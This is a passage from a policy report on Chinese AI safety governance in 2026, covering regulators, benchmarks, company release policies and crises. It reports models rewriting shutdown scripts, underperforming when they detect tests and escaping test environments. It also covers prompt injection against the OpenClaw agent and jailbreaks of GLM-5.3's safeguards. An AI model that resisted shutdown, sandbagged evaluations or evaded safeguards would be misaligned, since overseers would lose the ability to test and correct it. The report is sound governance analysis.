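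TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box of recent reported cases in which models altered a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that its pace and direction might escape human prediction and control.

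These statements on frontier AI risk are stronger than anything in the Outline. But in the same document, the drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and propose only active research on common rules for catastrophic risks. They also list foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, using *anquan* in the sense of secure supply.

The framework's most practical advice is about who should check AI safety. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails,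 the safeguards that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. Wang's admission is better evidence about current practice than the framework's principles.

### The CAC's warning of September 2026

Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five challenges at a press conference. According to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), they are technical weaknesses that nobody can fully remove, a jump in models' abilities that brings a risk of "extreme loss of control", agents with too much access to users' computers, misuse, and other countries' technological hegemony.

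Wang tied loss of control to recent incidents in which agents had escaped test environments and attacked live systems, and said that the risk called for high vigilance. On biology, she said that AI lowers the barrier to entry in fields such as genetics and could lead to research that crosses ethical limits, but she did not mention weapons. A state white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, had already described the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as an increasingly prominent risk. AI Safety in China pointed out that the paper's sections on biological and cyber threats did not mention AI. The CAC's warning is therefore a step forward on biology, though it concerns unethical research by scientists, not attacks.

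Her five challenges cover all four meanings of *anquan* from Section 1, so it is hard to tell which of them the CAC will fund and staff. Xi also spoke of loss of control in a public speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. In DigiChina's collection of comments on the speech, one contributor calls the reference new but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought Chinese leaders had raised the subject for discussion but had not made up their minds about it.

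### Rules for agents

Safety concerns and ordinary regulation have come closest together on agents, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can do everyday damage, such as deleting a customer's files, even when it threatens no one's survival. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision over an agent's actions to the user.

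TC260 has published a 90-page report that divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with a remedy for each. It also proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The proposals begin with a general security framework and include methods for testing agents. Concordia AI finds that the report mostly addresses near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but sees some concern about loss of control in its measures to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

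Limiting what an agent may do without permission helps against both a careless shopping assistant and a model that is trying to evade its operators. But the two need different tests, because a careless assistant will make its mistakes during an inspection, while a model that recognises the inspection may behave well until it is over. TC260 described the second problem in version 3.0. Its proposed standard for testing agents will show whether the committee can turn that description into a test procedure.

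Drafts often lose their hardest requirements before they become rules. The CAC's December 2025 draft on AI companions required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Under the final version, in force since July 2026, companies must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC strengthened protections for children and banned virtual partners for minors, but it relaxed the requirement that companies would have found hardest to meet at scale. Frontier testing would also be expensive, so a requirement for it could be weakened in the same way.

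### Ethics reviews and emergency plans

The final ethics review measures of 2 April 2026 are stricter than the draft. MIIT and nine other bodies removed the phrase "where conditions permit" from the duty to set up an ethics committee. High-risk projects need a second round of review by experts, and an outside service centre may not carry out both rounds for the same project.

The committees review projects before they begin, earlier than the CAC's assessment, so they could catch a dangerous experiment before anyone trains a model. Whether they do depends largely on which projects count as high-risk. The 2023 general rules on ethics reviews count three kinds of AI work as high-risk: systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health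 risks. A powerful general model could fall under the third, but a reviewer might equally decide that a model without a specific use isn't in such a setting.

CAICT plans to write some of the supporting standards and may open its own review centre. The centre would give the reviews competent staff, but CAICT would then be writing standards, getting paid to review under them and testing the resulting models.

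The government has extended the system it uses for floods and epidemics to cover AI accidents. The National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party and the State Council revised in February 2025, includes AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. AI Safety in China credits TC260's September 2025 emergency response guidelines with creating procedures and institutional foundations, though they barely cover frontier risks. In March 2026, Miao Wei called for an emergency mechanism, which suggests that the national plan had not yet produced one.

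Officials responding to a flood know which water level calls for which response. A comparable plan for AI would need to state which test result or incident triggers an alarm, who can order a company to shut down a model, and what to do if copies are already running elsewhere. The last question is the hardest for China because its leading companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

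### MIIT's benchmark and CAICT's tests

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark. Chen reports that the benchmark will cover six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine automated attacks with human oversight and look for ways around a model's safeguards.

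MIIT's institute wants the benchmark to cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's basic requirements also list 31 risks in five categories, so the institute has probably taken over the list that the CAC already uses. If so, the benchmark could make content testing more rigorous and more comparable between models, but it would add little on weapons or loss of control. The first category on TC260's list is core socialist values, so "value alignment" is probably further from frontier safety than it sounds.

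CAICT has gone further. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", an early attempt to measure the kind of motives behind loss of control. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the early 2025 update reported only on hallucinations. Ding first concluded that the scope had shrunk, but later corrected himself because he had missed CAICT's tests of coding models.

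CAICT's tests of 15 open-source models are the best official Chinese evidence on a dangerous ability. Non-experts obtained attack code, and CAICT found that 9.5 percent of the outputs in that part of the test could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of advanced attempts to trick them and resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT named the three companies but anonymised most individual results, so a customer couldn't tell which two models it had rated as high risk.

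The 2026 round has the same weakness, since companies sign up voluntarily and those that expect a bad result can stay away. CAICT tests the participants' models in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests that Ding lists cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, automated security tools and how independently AI can write code. The last bears at least indirectly on loss of control.

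CAICT's November 2025 report ranked risks with a formula that weighed severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two, which made it a medium-to-low priority. Leaks from chatbots ranked higher because they happen often. CAICT doesn't appear to have revised the ranking since, and its 2026 tests show no sign of a change.

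However, the regulators above and around CAICT now treat the risk as more likely than its ranking assumed. The CAC describes extreme loss of control as an emerging risk, and TC260 lists cases. Applied to the same facts today, CAICT's formula should give the risk a higher priority. Such a formula tends to rank a rare catastrophe low until something similar has happened.

### Whether anyone has held back a model

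The clearest case of a delayed release in China was a company's own decision. In August 2026, the developer Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights. There is no public sign that a regulator asked for the delay or reviewed the results. Once the weights were published, anyone could download them, and Z.ai could not withdraw the copies.

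No published case shows the CAC refusing or delaying a model because it could help someone cause harm or might escape control. The CAC doesn't publish refusals, so there may be some. But the assessment gives officials no score to base such a refusal on, and the products they are known to have removed were removed for other reasons. The law professor Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming. The rules depend mainly, she says in a passage quoted by Ding, on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

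Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, argues that American debates overlook how much China has already built, including assessments, filing, technical standards and government oversight. This is true, and it is the best argument for having regulators absorb AI safety. The CAC has trained reviewers in every province and companies used to filing with it. It can also suspend a service, which most countries' AI safety institutes can't do.

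The argument against absorption is that these reviewers have learned to judge things like a chatbot's answer about Party history, but few of them are likely to be able to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Companies employ people to write keyword lists and question banks, and the same people would probably write any report the CAC requested on loss of control. Officials would then receive a larger file and think they had dealt with a problem nobody had tested for.

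The evidence so far supports the critics' view of what the CAC tests, though it also supports the optimists' view of what the CAC could do. Concern about frontier risk has led quickly to warnings and frameworks, but much more slowly to tests or other requirements that a company can fail. Standards may narrow this gap. In November 2026 officials described planned safety standards covering development through deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of the news reports, gives no date for them.

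TC260 could make a modest start by adding a sixth category to its list of 31 risks, covering help with weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. Unlike the other categories, this one would need to count a single dangerous answer as a failure and have outside testers run the tests, including on models whose weights the company intends to publish. It would be easier to add 20 questions for each new risk, set a 90 percent pass mark and let the company test itself, but a model as capable as GLM-5.3 could pass.

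## What provinces and companies do with central priorities

The CAC can change a national test, but provinces and cities have to carry out most of the Outline, and companies build the models. Within limits, these local governments and companies decide which central goals to take seriously.

### Why officials enforce some policies and neglect others

*Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, 1999) uses interviews with officials and villagers, as well as official documents, to examine which central policies rural officials carried out. In the 1990s, these officials strictly enforced central policies that villagers hated, such as birth control and the collection of fees, but often ignored ones that villagers wanted, such as fair village elections and limits on those fees.

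O'Brien and Li traced the pattern to how superiors managed rural officials. A county could count births and money collected, and it judged township leaders against targets for both. It had no comparable measure of whether an election was fair. Township leaders also owed their posts to the county, so a villager who complained had little power over them, even when citing a central document.

The same incentives explain the different ways local governments respond to central goals. Copying the wording of a central document takes almost no effort and shows loyalty. Officials enlarge a goal when a bigger number may impress their superiors or attract investment. They repeat a goal without acting on it when nobody above them can tell whether they have acted.

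AI safety is in a weaker position than village elections were. Villagers knew when officials had rigged a vote or overcharged them, and some protested. Very few city residents can tell whether a local company has tested a model for dangerous abilities, so officials feel little pressure from residents either.

### Inflated targets in local AI plans

Provinces and cities wrote many AI plans after the State Council issued its national plan in 2017. Their targets for the size of the industry added up to more than double the national target of 150 billion yuan for 2020. China's core AI industry was worth an estimated 57 billion yuan in 2019, less than a fifth of the combined local targets. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng called the local targets "grossly inflated".

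Some governments met their targets. Hunan, in central China, aimed for an industry worth 10 billion yuan by 2021 and seems to have reached that a year early. Heilongjiang, a poorer province in the north-east, aimed for 5 billion by 2020, but in 2019 the provincial branch of the Jiusan Society, one of China's minor legal parties, warned that the province lacked research capacity, infrastructure and investment. Few local governments published follow-up reports, so it is hard to say how many others missed their targets.

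A comparison of word frequencies and similar passages in four national AI documents and 28 provincial and city ones shows that national and local governments both put applications ahead of basic research. Much of the local text was boilerplate, especially on guiding ideology. Word frequencies can't show what a government spent, and these plans predate the chatbot boom. But the preference makes sense for a local leader who expects to change posts within a few years, because a hospital can start using an AI tool in months, while basic research and safety research may produce nothing before the leader moves on.

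The current national documents also push provinces toward AI adoption and the digital economy, because they set figures for both that a province can match or exceed. A province that wanted a figure for AI safety would have to set its own, and its leaders would get no credit in the national statistics for meeting it.

### What local trials can show

Provinces also try policies out before the central government adopts them. *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), by Shaoda Wang and David Yang, collected more than 600 experiments that central ministries had started since 1980 and compared the places that took part with the rest of the country.

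In more than 80 percent of the experiments, the test sites were more economically developed than average. Local politicians also tried to make the trials succeed by putting in extra resources that other places could not match once the policy went nationwide. Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results, so its national policies rested partly on overly favourable evidence.

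AI+ appeared in local policy before it became a national initiative. In *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, traces the label in local policy to about 2019. That year Shanghai opened a pilot zone for AI in manufacturing, transport and daily life. Beijing's city government promoted "AI+health" in 2020, and the national work report took up AI+ in 2024. Nine days after the State Council issued the full initiative in August 2025, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC issued their own version for energy, which aims for a world-leading level by 2030. The Jamestown Foundation also reports doubts about whether local governments have the money to spread AI this widely. The early programs in Shanghai and Beijing are weak evidence on this question because both cities are wealthy.

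Running policy trials only in rich cities would be less of a problem for frontier models, because most of the leading developers are there. If Shanghai used Shanghai AI Lab staff to test models before release, planners would learn little about how this would work in Heilongjiang, but few people build frontier models in that province. The larger obstacle is that the host city benefits when its companies release models quickly.

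### Seventeen companies and a list of promises

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with MIIT's think tank CAICT, had launched the text. According to AI Safety in China, the companies promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
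- test models rigorously, for example by red teaming;
- strengthen the security of data, software and hardware;
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and embodied AI.

CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks as examples. This follow-up makes the commitments firmer than most voluntary ones, but the text sets no penalties. The text also puts less emphasis on risk thresholds, the points at which a danger becomes unacceptable, than the commitments three Chinese companies signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. A company could therefore set up a safety team, test a model and release it whatever the test results.

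Some outside checks followed. In 2025, CAICT rated 15 coding models, all from three of the signatories. Transparency lagged further behind. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them (about 31). The period begins well before the companies signed, so the average may hide a recent improvement, but by its end the signatories had had almost 21 months to publish more reports.

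### ByteDance's two departments

ByteDance has created one department with "safety" in its name and planned another with a very different role. In August 2026 Chinese media reported a new top-level department called AI Data and *Anquan*, which ranks alongside Seed, the company's AI research team. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) traces it to a global data team from 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to run platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

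According to 36氪's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, the core job of ByteDance's new data department is to supply data for all of the company's large models. Its staff set standards, buy, generate and clean data, and check its quality. The original team included people working on security and compliance, but nothing in the report indicates that the department tests models for dangerous abilities. ByteDance had not replied to the outlet's questions by publication.

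The Model-Alignment & Preparedness department that Seed planned in October is much closer to what safety researchers mean by "alignment". Its ten planned hires are few for ByteDance, where more than a thousand people evaluate data for the video model Seedance, according to 36氪.

### A two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, apparently because of its own test results. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company reports that the model's skill at cyberattacks "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 29 to 105 out of 869 tasks, with a two-hour limit per task.

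The company underestimated the speed of the change, but it can't have been surprised by the direction, because it had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, as Axios reported.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company's own figures were alarming enough to explain the decision, but foreign scrutiny may also have played a part. In July CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping agents develop attacks.

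Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only if an organisation has more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue and wants to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Small cloud providers need no review, and criminals who download the weights would ignore the licence.

The extra two weeks did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that restricts access to its own most capable cyber models, so they have an interest in the comparison, but CAISI's finding on the previous model makes their result more credible. People who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with further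 training, so a longer delay would mainly have given defenders more time to fix their software.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping, Axios reported. Zhipu also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. A permanent hold would have denied this help to anyone Zhipu had not approved. It would also have hurt the company commercially, since Zhipu is loss-making and free weights are part of what attracts developers to a Chinese model over an American one.

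### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek has gone further, at least in writing. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy for managing "systemic risk", which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model approved for use through DeepSeek's website or programming interface needs separate approval before its weights can be released for download. DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect the online version, because the downloaded weights don't include them.

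刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the fullest account of the tiers. DeepSeek compares a new model with its rivals in each of the four areas:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier of models with controlled access | Extra analysis against red lines, strict mitigation and approval by the ethics committee |
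| L3 | At or above that frontier | Proof of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release if it judges the risk unacceptable. This improves on the 2024 commitments because a bad result now has a consequence, at least inside the company.

The weakness is that a model's tier depends on how competing models score. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is then in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a careless rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and avoids the extra analysis, although it is no less dangerous.

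DeepSeek could reply that its model adds little risk because anyone who wants a weapon would download the rival's model instead. That is a fair point about weapons, but a weaker one about loss of control, because a second model that resists its operators adds its own risk whatever the first one does. Also, if every developer used the same rule, the least careful would set the standard for all of them.

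DeepSeek had a recent reason for concern when the policy appeared. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone running the downloaded weights would be closer to the condition without guardrails. Concordia AI's test is probably the third-party assessment that Thorbecke reports DeepSeek had commissioned.

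The policy also seems designed for regulators at home and abroad. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has nearly the same four categories, but adds radiological and nuclear risks to the chemical and biological ones. An AI science and technology ethics committee, of the kind that MIIT's April 2026 measures require, is in charge of the policy. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that the committee both supervises the policy and carries it out. MIIT's rule may therefore have led a leading developer to make an internal body responsible for frontier safety.

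The committee in charge isn't independent, however. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, come from management and from teams that include safety, legal affairs, product and operations, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. 刘, writing for the business news outlet Yicai, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### Whom the companies are answering

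| Step | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by 17 companies, December 2024 | MIIT's think tank | CAICT asked for details of how they carried them out |
| ByteDance's data and safety department, August 2026 | The company's need for training data | Its core job is supplying data |
| Seed's alignment department, October 2026 | The company's own models | Extra spending on the safety of agents |
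| Hold on GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The company's own tests, perhaps foreign scrutiny | Model card; CAISI's July assessment |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Regulators in China and Europe, and an outside test | European risk categories, ethics committee, Concordia AI's result |

None of the five has a visible link to the Outline. DeepSeek's ethics committee comes closest, since the Outline calls for ethical guidelines on AI, but MIIT had drafted its measures before the NPC approved the plan.

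Companies act on safety even without a target, and lately they have been doing so faster, which is an obvious objection to studying plans at all. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed. Thorbecke expects self-interest to achieve more than a treaty would, partly because Beijing has little reason to tolerate machines that escape the Party's control.

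The objection is correct that progress doesn't require a plan target, and the companies' recent steps deal with frontier risk more directly than anything in the Outline. But companies choose which steps to take, and some of those steps also serve their own interests. Alibaba, for example, can charge for access to a closed model. Companies can also withdraw a policy as easily as they published it. The greater problem is a company that does nothing, because one careless release of open weights can undo the caution of several others. Voluntary promises don't bind such a company. A common requirement would, but only the CAC, MIIT or a future AI law could impose one on every developer.

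A numerical target in a plan could make matters worse if it rewarded companies for having a policy, since a developer can quickly copy DeepSeek's 12-page one. Published results would be harder to fake. CAICT could start by publishing what the companies that signed in 2024 told it about their safety teams and tests.

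## How crises, leaders and foreign commitments change priorities between plans

The drafters of a five-year plan have to guess what leaders will care about for the next five years, but an accident, a new technology or a foreign deal can change those priorities within days. Companies can also move abruptly without waiting for a plan, as DeepSeek and Zhipu did in 2026 when they changed how they release models.

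### Two plans overtaken

The NPC approved the 12th Outline on 14 March 2011, three days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant began. The planners wanted China to start building 40 gigawatts of nuclear power in five years, nearly four times what it then had in operation. Two days after the vote, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting that suspended approvals for new reactors and ordered inspections of every plant running or under construction.

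The government halted reactor approvals five days after the Fukushima accident, and the inspections took about nine months. In October 2012, 19 months after the accident, it published a nuclear safety plan with an estimated cost of 79.8 billion yuan up to 2015. The State Council also resumed approvals that month, but only for a few coastal sites and only for reactors that met the newest safety standards. In September 2017, six and a half years after the accident, the NPC's Standing Committee passed a Nuclear Safety Law, which provided for inspectors at reactor sites and required operators to disclose safety information.

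COVID-19 broke out at the start of the 13th plan's last year. On 14 February 2020, three weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan, Xi told a Party meeting to make biosecurity part of the national security system and to speed up a biosecurity law. The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed it on 17 October. Under the law, organisations that carry out banned biotechnology work face fines of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if they made large profits, and the people responsible can be banned from the field for ten years to life. The law also set up a national coordination mechanism. In May 2020 the government announced 1 trillion yuan in special bonds for the pandemic response, which local governments could spend on health facilities, among other things. A new national disease control agency opened a year later.

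The same law restricts foreigners' access to Chinese genetic samples, an older security concern that has little to do with epidemics. Laws passed in response to a crisis can also cover security concerns that predate it.

In both cases officials had an existing regulator or bill to work with. A regulator had overseen reactors since the 1980s, so the State Council could stop new ones by withholding approval. Legislators had given the biosecurity bill its first reading in October 2019, before the first known COVID-19 cases. China has less of this groundwork for frontier AI. The CAC approves public chatbots but not training runs, and the government has published no draft of an AI law. After a serious AI accident, officials could probably pull a chatbot within hours, but they would have to improvise any further response.

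### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, spread quickly in China in early 2026. It can read files, browse the web and use its users' accounts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the official response. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of serious security risks in some versions. In mid-March, around the time the NPC voted on the Outline, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak its user's data.

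A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, an audience few official documents on AI safety reach.

CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the agent. The AI Industry Alliance, which had launched the 2024 company commitments, tested cloud platforms that offered OpenClaw. It had already persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on agent safety in early February. The CAC issued joint guidelines on agents in May.

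On 20 March TC260 also created a working group devoted to AI safety. It had previously handled the subject in a group that also covered quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a public security research institute and a state testing centre. At its first meeting Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents and guardrails, but not weapons or loss of control.

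OpenClaw more likely sped up work already under way than prompted the new group, since a committee rarely plans one in a few weeks. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark on 10 February, only five days after the first warning, so that work must have started earlier. OpenClaw's risks were easier to act on than frontier risks because millions of people could see the problem and cybersecurity agencies already knew they were responsible for it.

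### Mythos

In spring 2026, the American company Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. By her account, they then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed.

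This concern is about an attack by someone else's AI, so it gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication but hardly any reason to test its own models for signs of deception. Lee also sees a split between officials who want to limit dependence on American technology and those who want faster development. She expects Beijing to tighten the rules for agents while it speeds up their use.

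Chinese foreign policy experts also began discussing Mythos. In May an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a respected think tank, cited it as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other problems. Sixth Tone reported that by July Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

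The clearest result was diplomatic. Lee thinks Mythos partly drove the push for AI talks before the Beijing summit in May. China also introduced export controls on AI, but these are harder to trace to Mythos. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), cites July press reports that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, though laboratory leaders said they felt no pressure to close their models. While the measure was still under discussion, Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she could not tell whether its purpose was safety or keeping Chinese know-how at home. The controls were in place by late October, and Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

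### Xi in Shanghai

On 17 July Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Vaid (2026) reports in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that it was his first in-person appearance there. Until then, his best-known remarks on AI had come from closed Politburo sessions, such as the one in April 2025, and outsiders saw only summaries of those sessions.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that Xi repeated his formula of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. Arcesati notes that Xi had already warned of loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies, but is not known to have applied the term to AI specifically before Shanghai.

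Xi gave figures for his promises to developing countries but attached no number, date or agency to the passage on risk. Over five years China will offer these countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Nearly five months later, developers still face no compulsory test for dangerous abilities. After the speech, NDRC renewed its promise of an AI law and TC260 strengthened its warnings, but the State Council had already asked for the law in May, and TC260 updates its framework every September anyway.

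Schaefer's forecast may still prove right, because five months is a short time to write a technical rule. But Xi gave much less direction in Shanghai, where he described the kind of system he wanted without saying who should build it, than in February 2020, when he told officials to speed up a particular bill.

### The state security minister's article

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a magazine published by the CAC that China should quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, which he called a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses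 in computer systems and write malicious software.

The ministry has considerable power and its own sources of information, so its interest could move AI up the agenda quickly. But its job is to counter espionage and subversion, and AI controls designed around that work would focus first on foreign influence and forbidden content. Chen's warning about cyberattacks does overlap with frontier AI risks. The article has not publicly led to any new body, budget or rule.

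| Event in 2026 | What followed within months | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February–March | TC260's working group and draft guide; joint guidelines on agents in May | A body and guidance |
| Mythos, spring | Talks with the United States; perhaps export controls in autumn | Diplomacy, possibly a rule |
| Xi's speech, July | Training places and centres for developing countries; renewed promises at home | Numbers abroad, statements at home |
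| Chen's article, September | Nothing that can be traced to it | Statement |

None of the four led to a publicly announced budget for AI safety. China announced a nuclear safety budget 19 months after the Fukushima meltdowns, so it is too early to call this a failure. But nothing in 2026 frightened officials as much as the meltdowns did.

### Promises made abroad

Foreign commitments could also put pressure on ministries, because breaking a promise to other governments is embarrassing. At the July 2025 World AI Conference, the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), the plan's safety provisions include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing information on threats, and more research on interpretability. The organisers issued the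 plan under the conference's name, not the central government's, and named no agency to carry it out.

Existing bodies would do the work. TC260 and CAICT would have to agree on tests with foreign counterparts, CNCERT could share information on threats, and MOST and NSFC would fund the research. The Outline later included early warning and interpretability, which also suited domestic goals, but its paragraph on AI safety does not mention tests recognised abroad. Zhou Bowen raised the idea of such tests again at the TC260 working group's first meeting, so it has at least reached people who write standards.

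The conference also produced smaller results. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the opening ceremony included the launch of a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, based at Fudan University. CAICT and its partners updated the company commitments, adding a promise to take part in international safety dialogues, and five more companies signed. CAICT published short summaries of 43 practices, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does.

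At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn, still with few details, according to AI Safety in China. On 16 July 2026, a year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the members and note that no major Western democracy joined.

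WAICO became an institution faster than any of China's other foreign AI commitments, and its work is mostly training, infrastructure and access to computing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China at the same conference where NDRC issued an action plan on AI development cooperation, and the organization's headquarters are in Shanghai. Member countries may learn to use Chinese models, but the published aims include nothing that would make Chinese developers test their models more carefully.

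### The dialogue with Washington

China's foreign commitment most relevant to frontier risk is with the United States. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, and later that year their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for two years. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it could begin in four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

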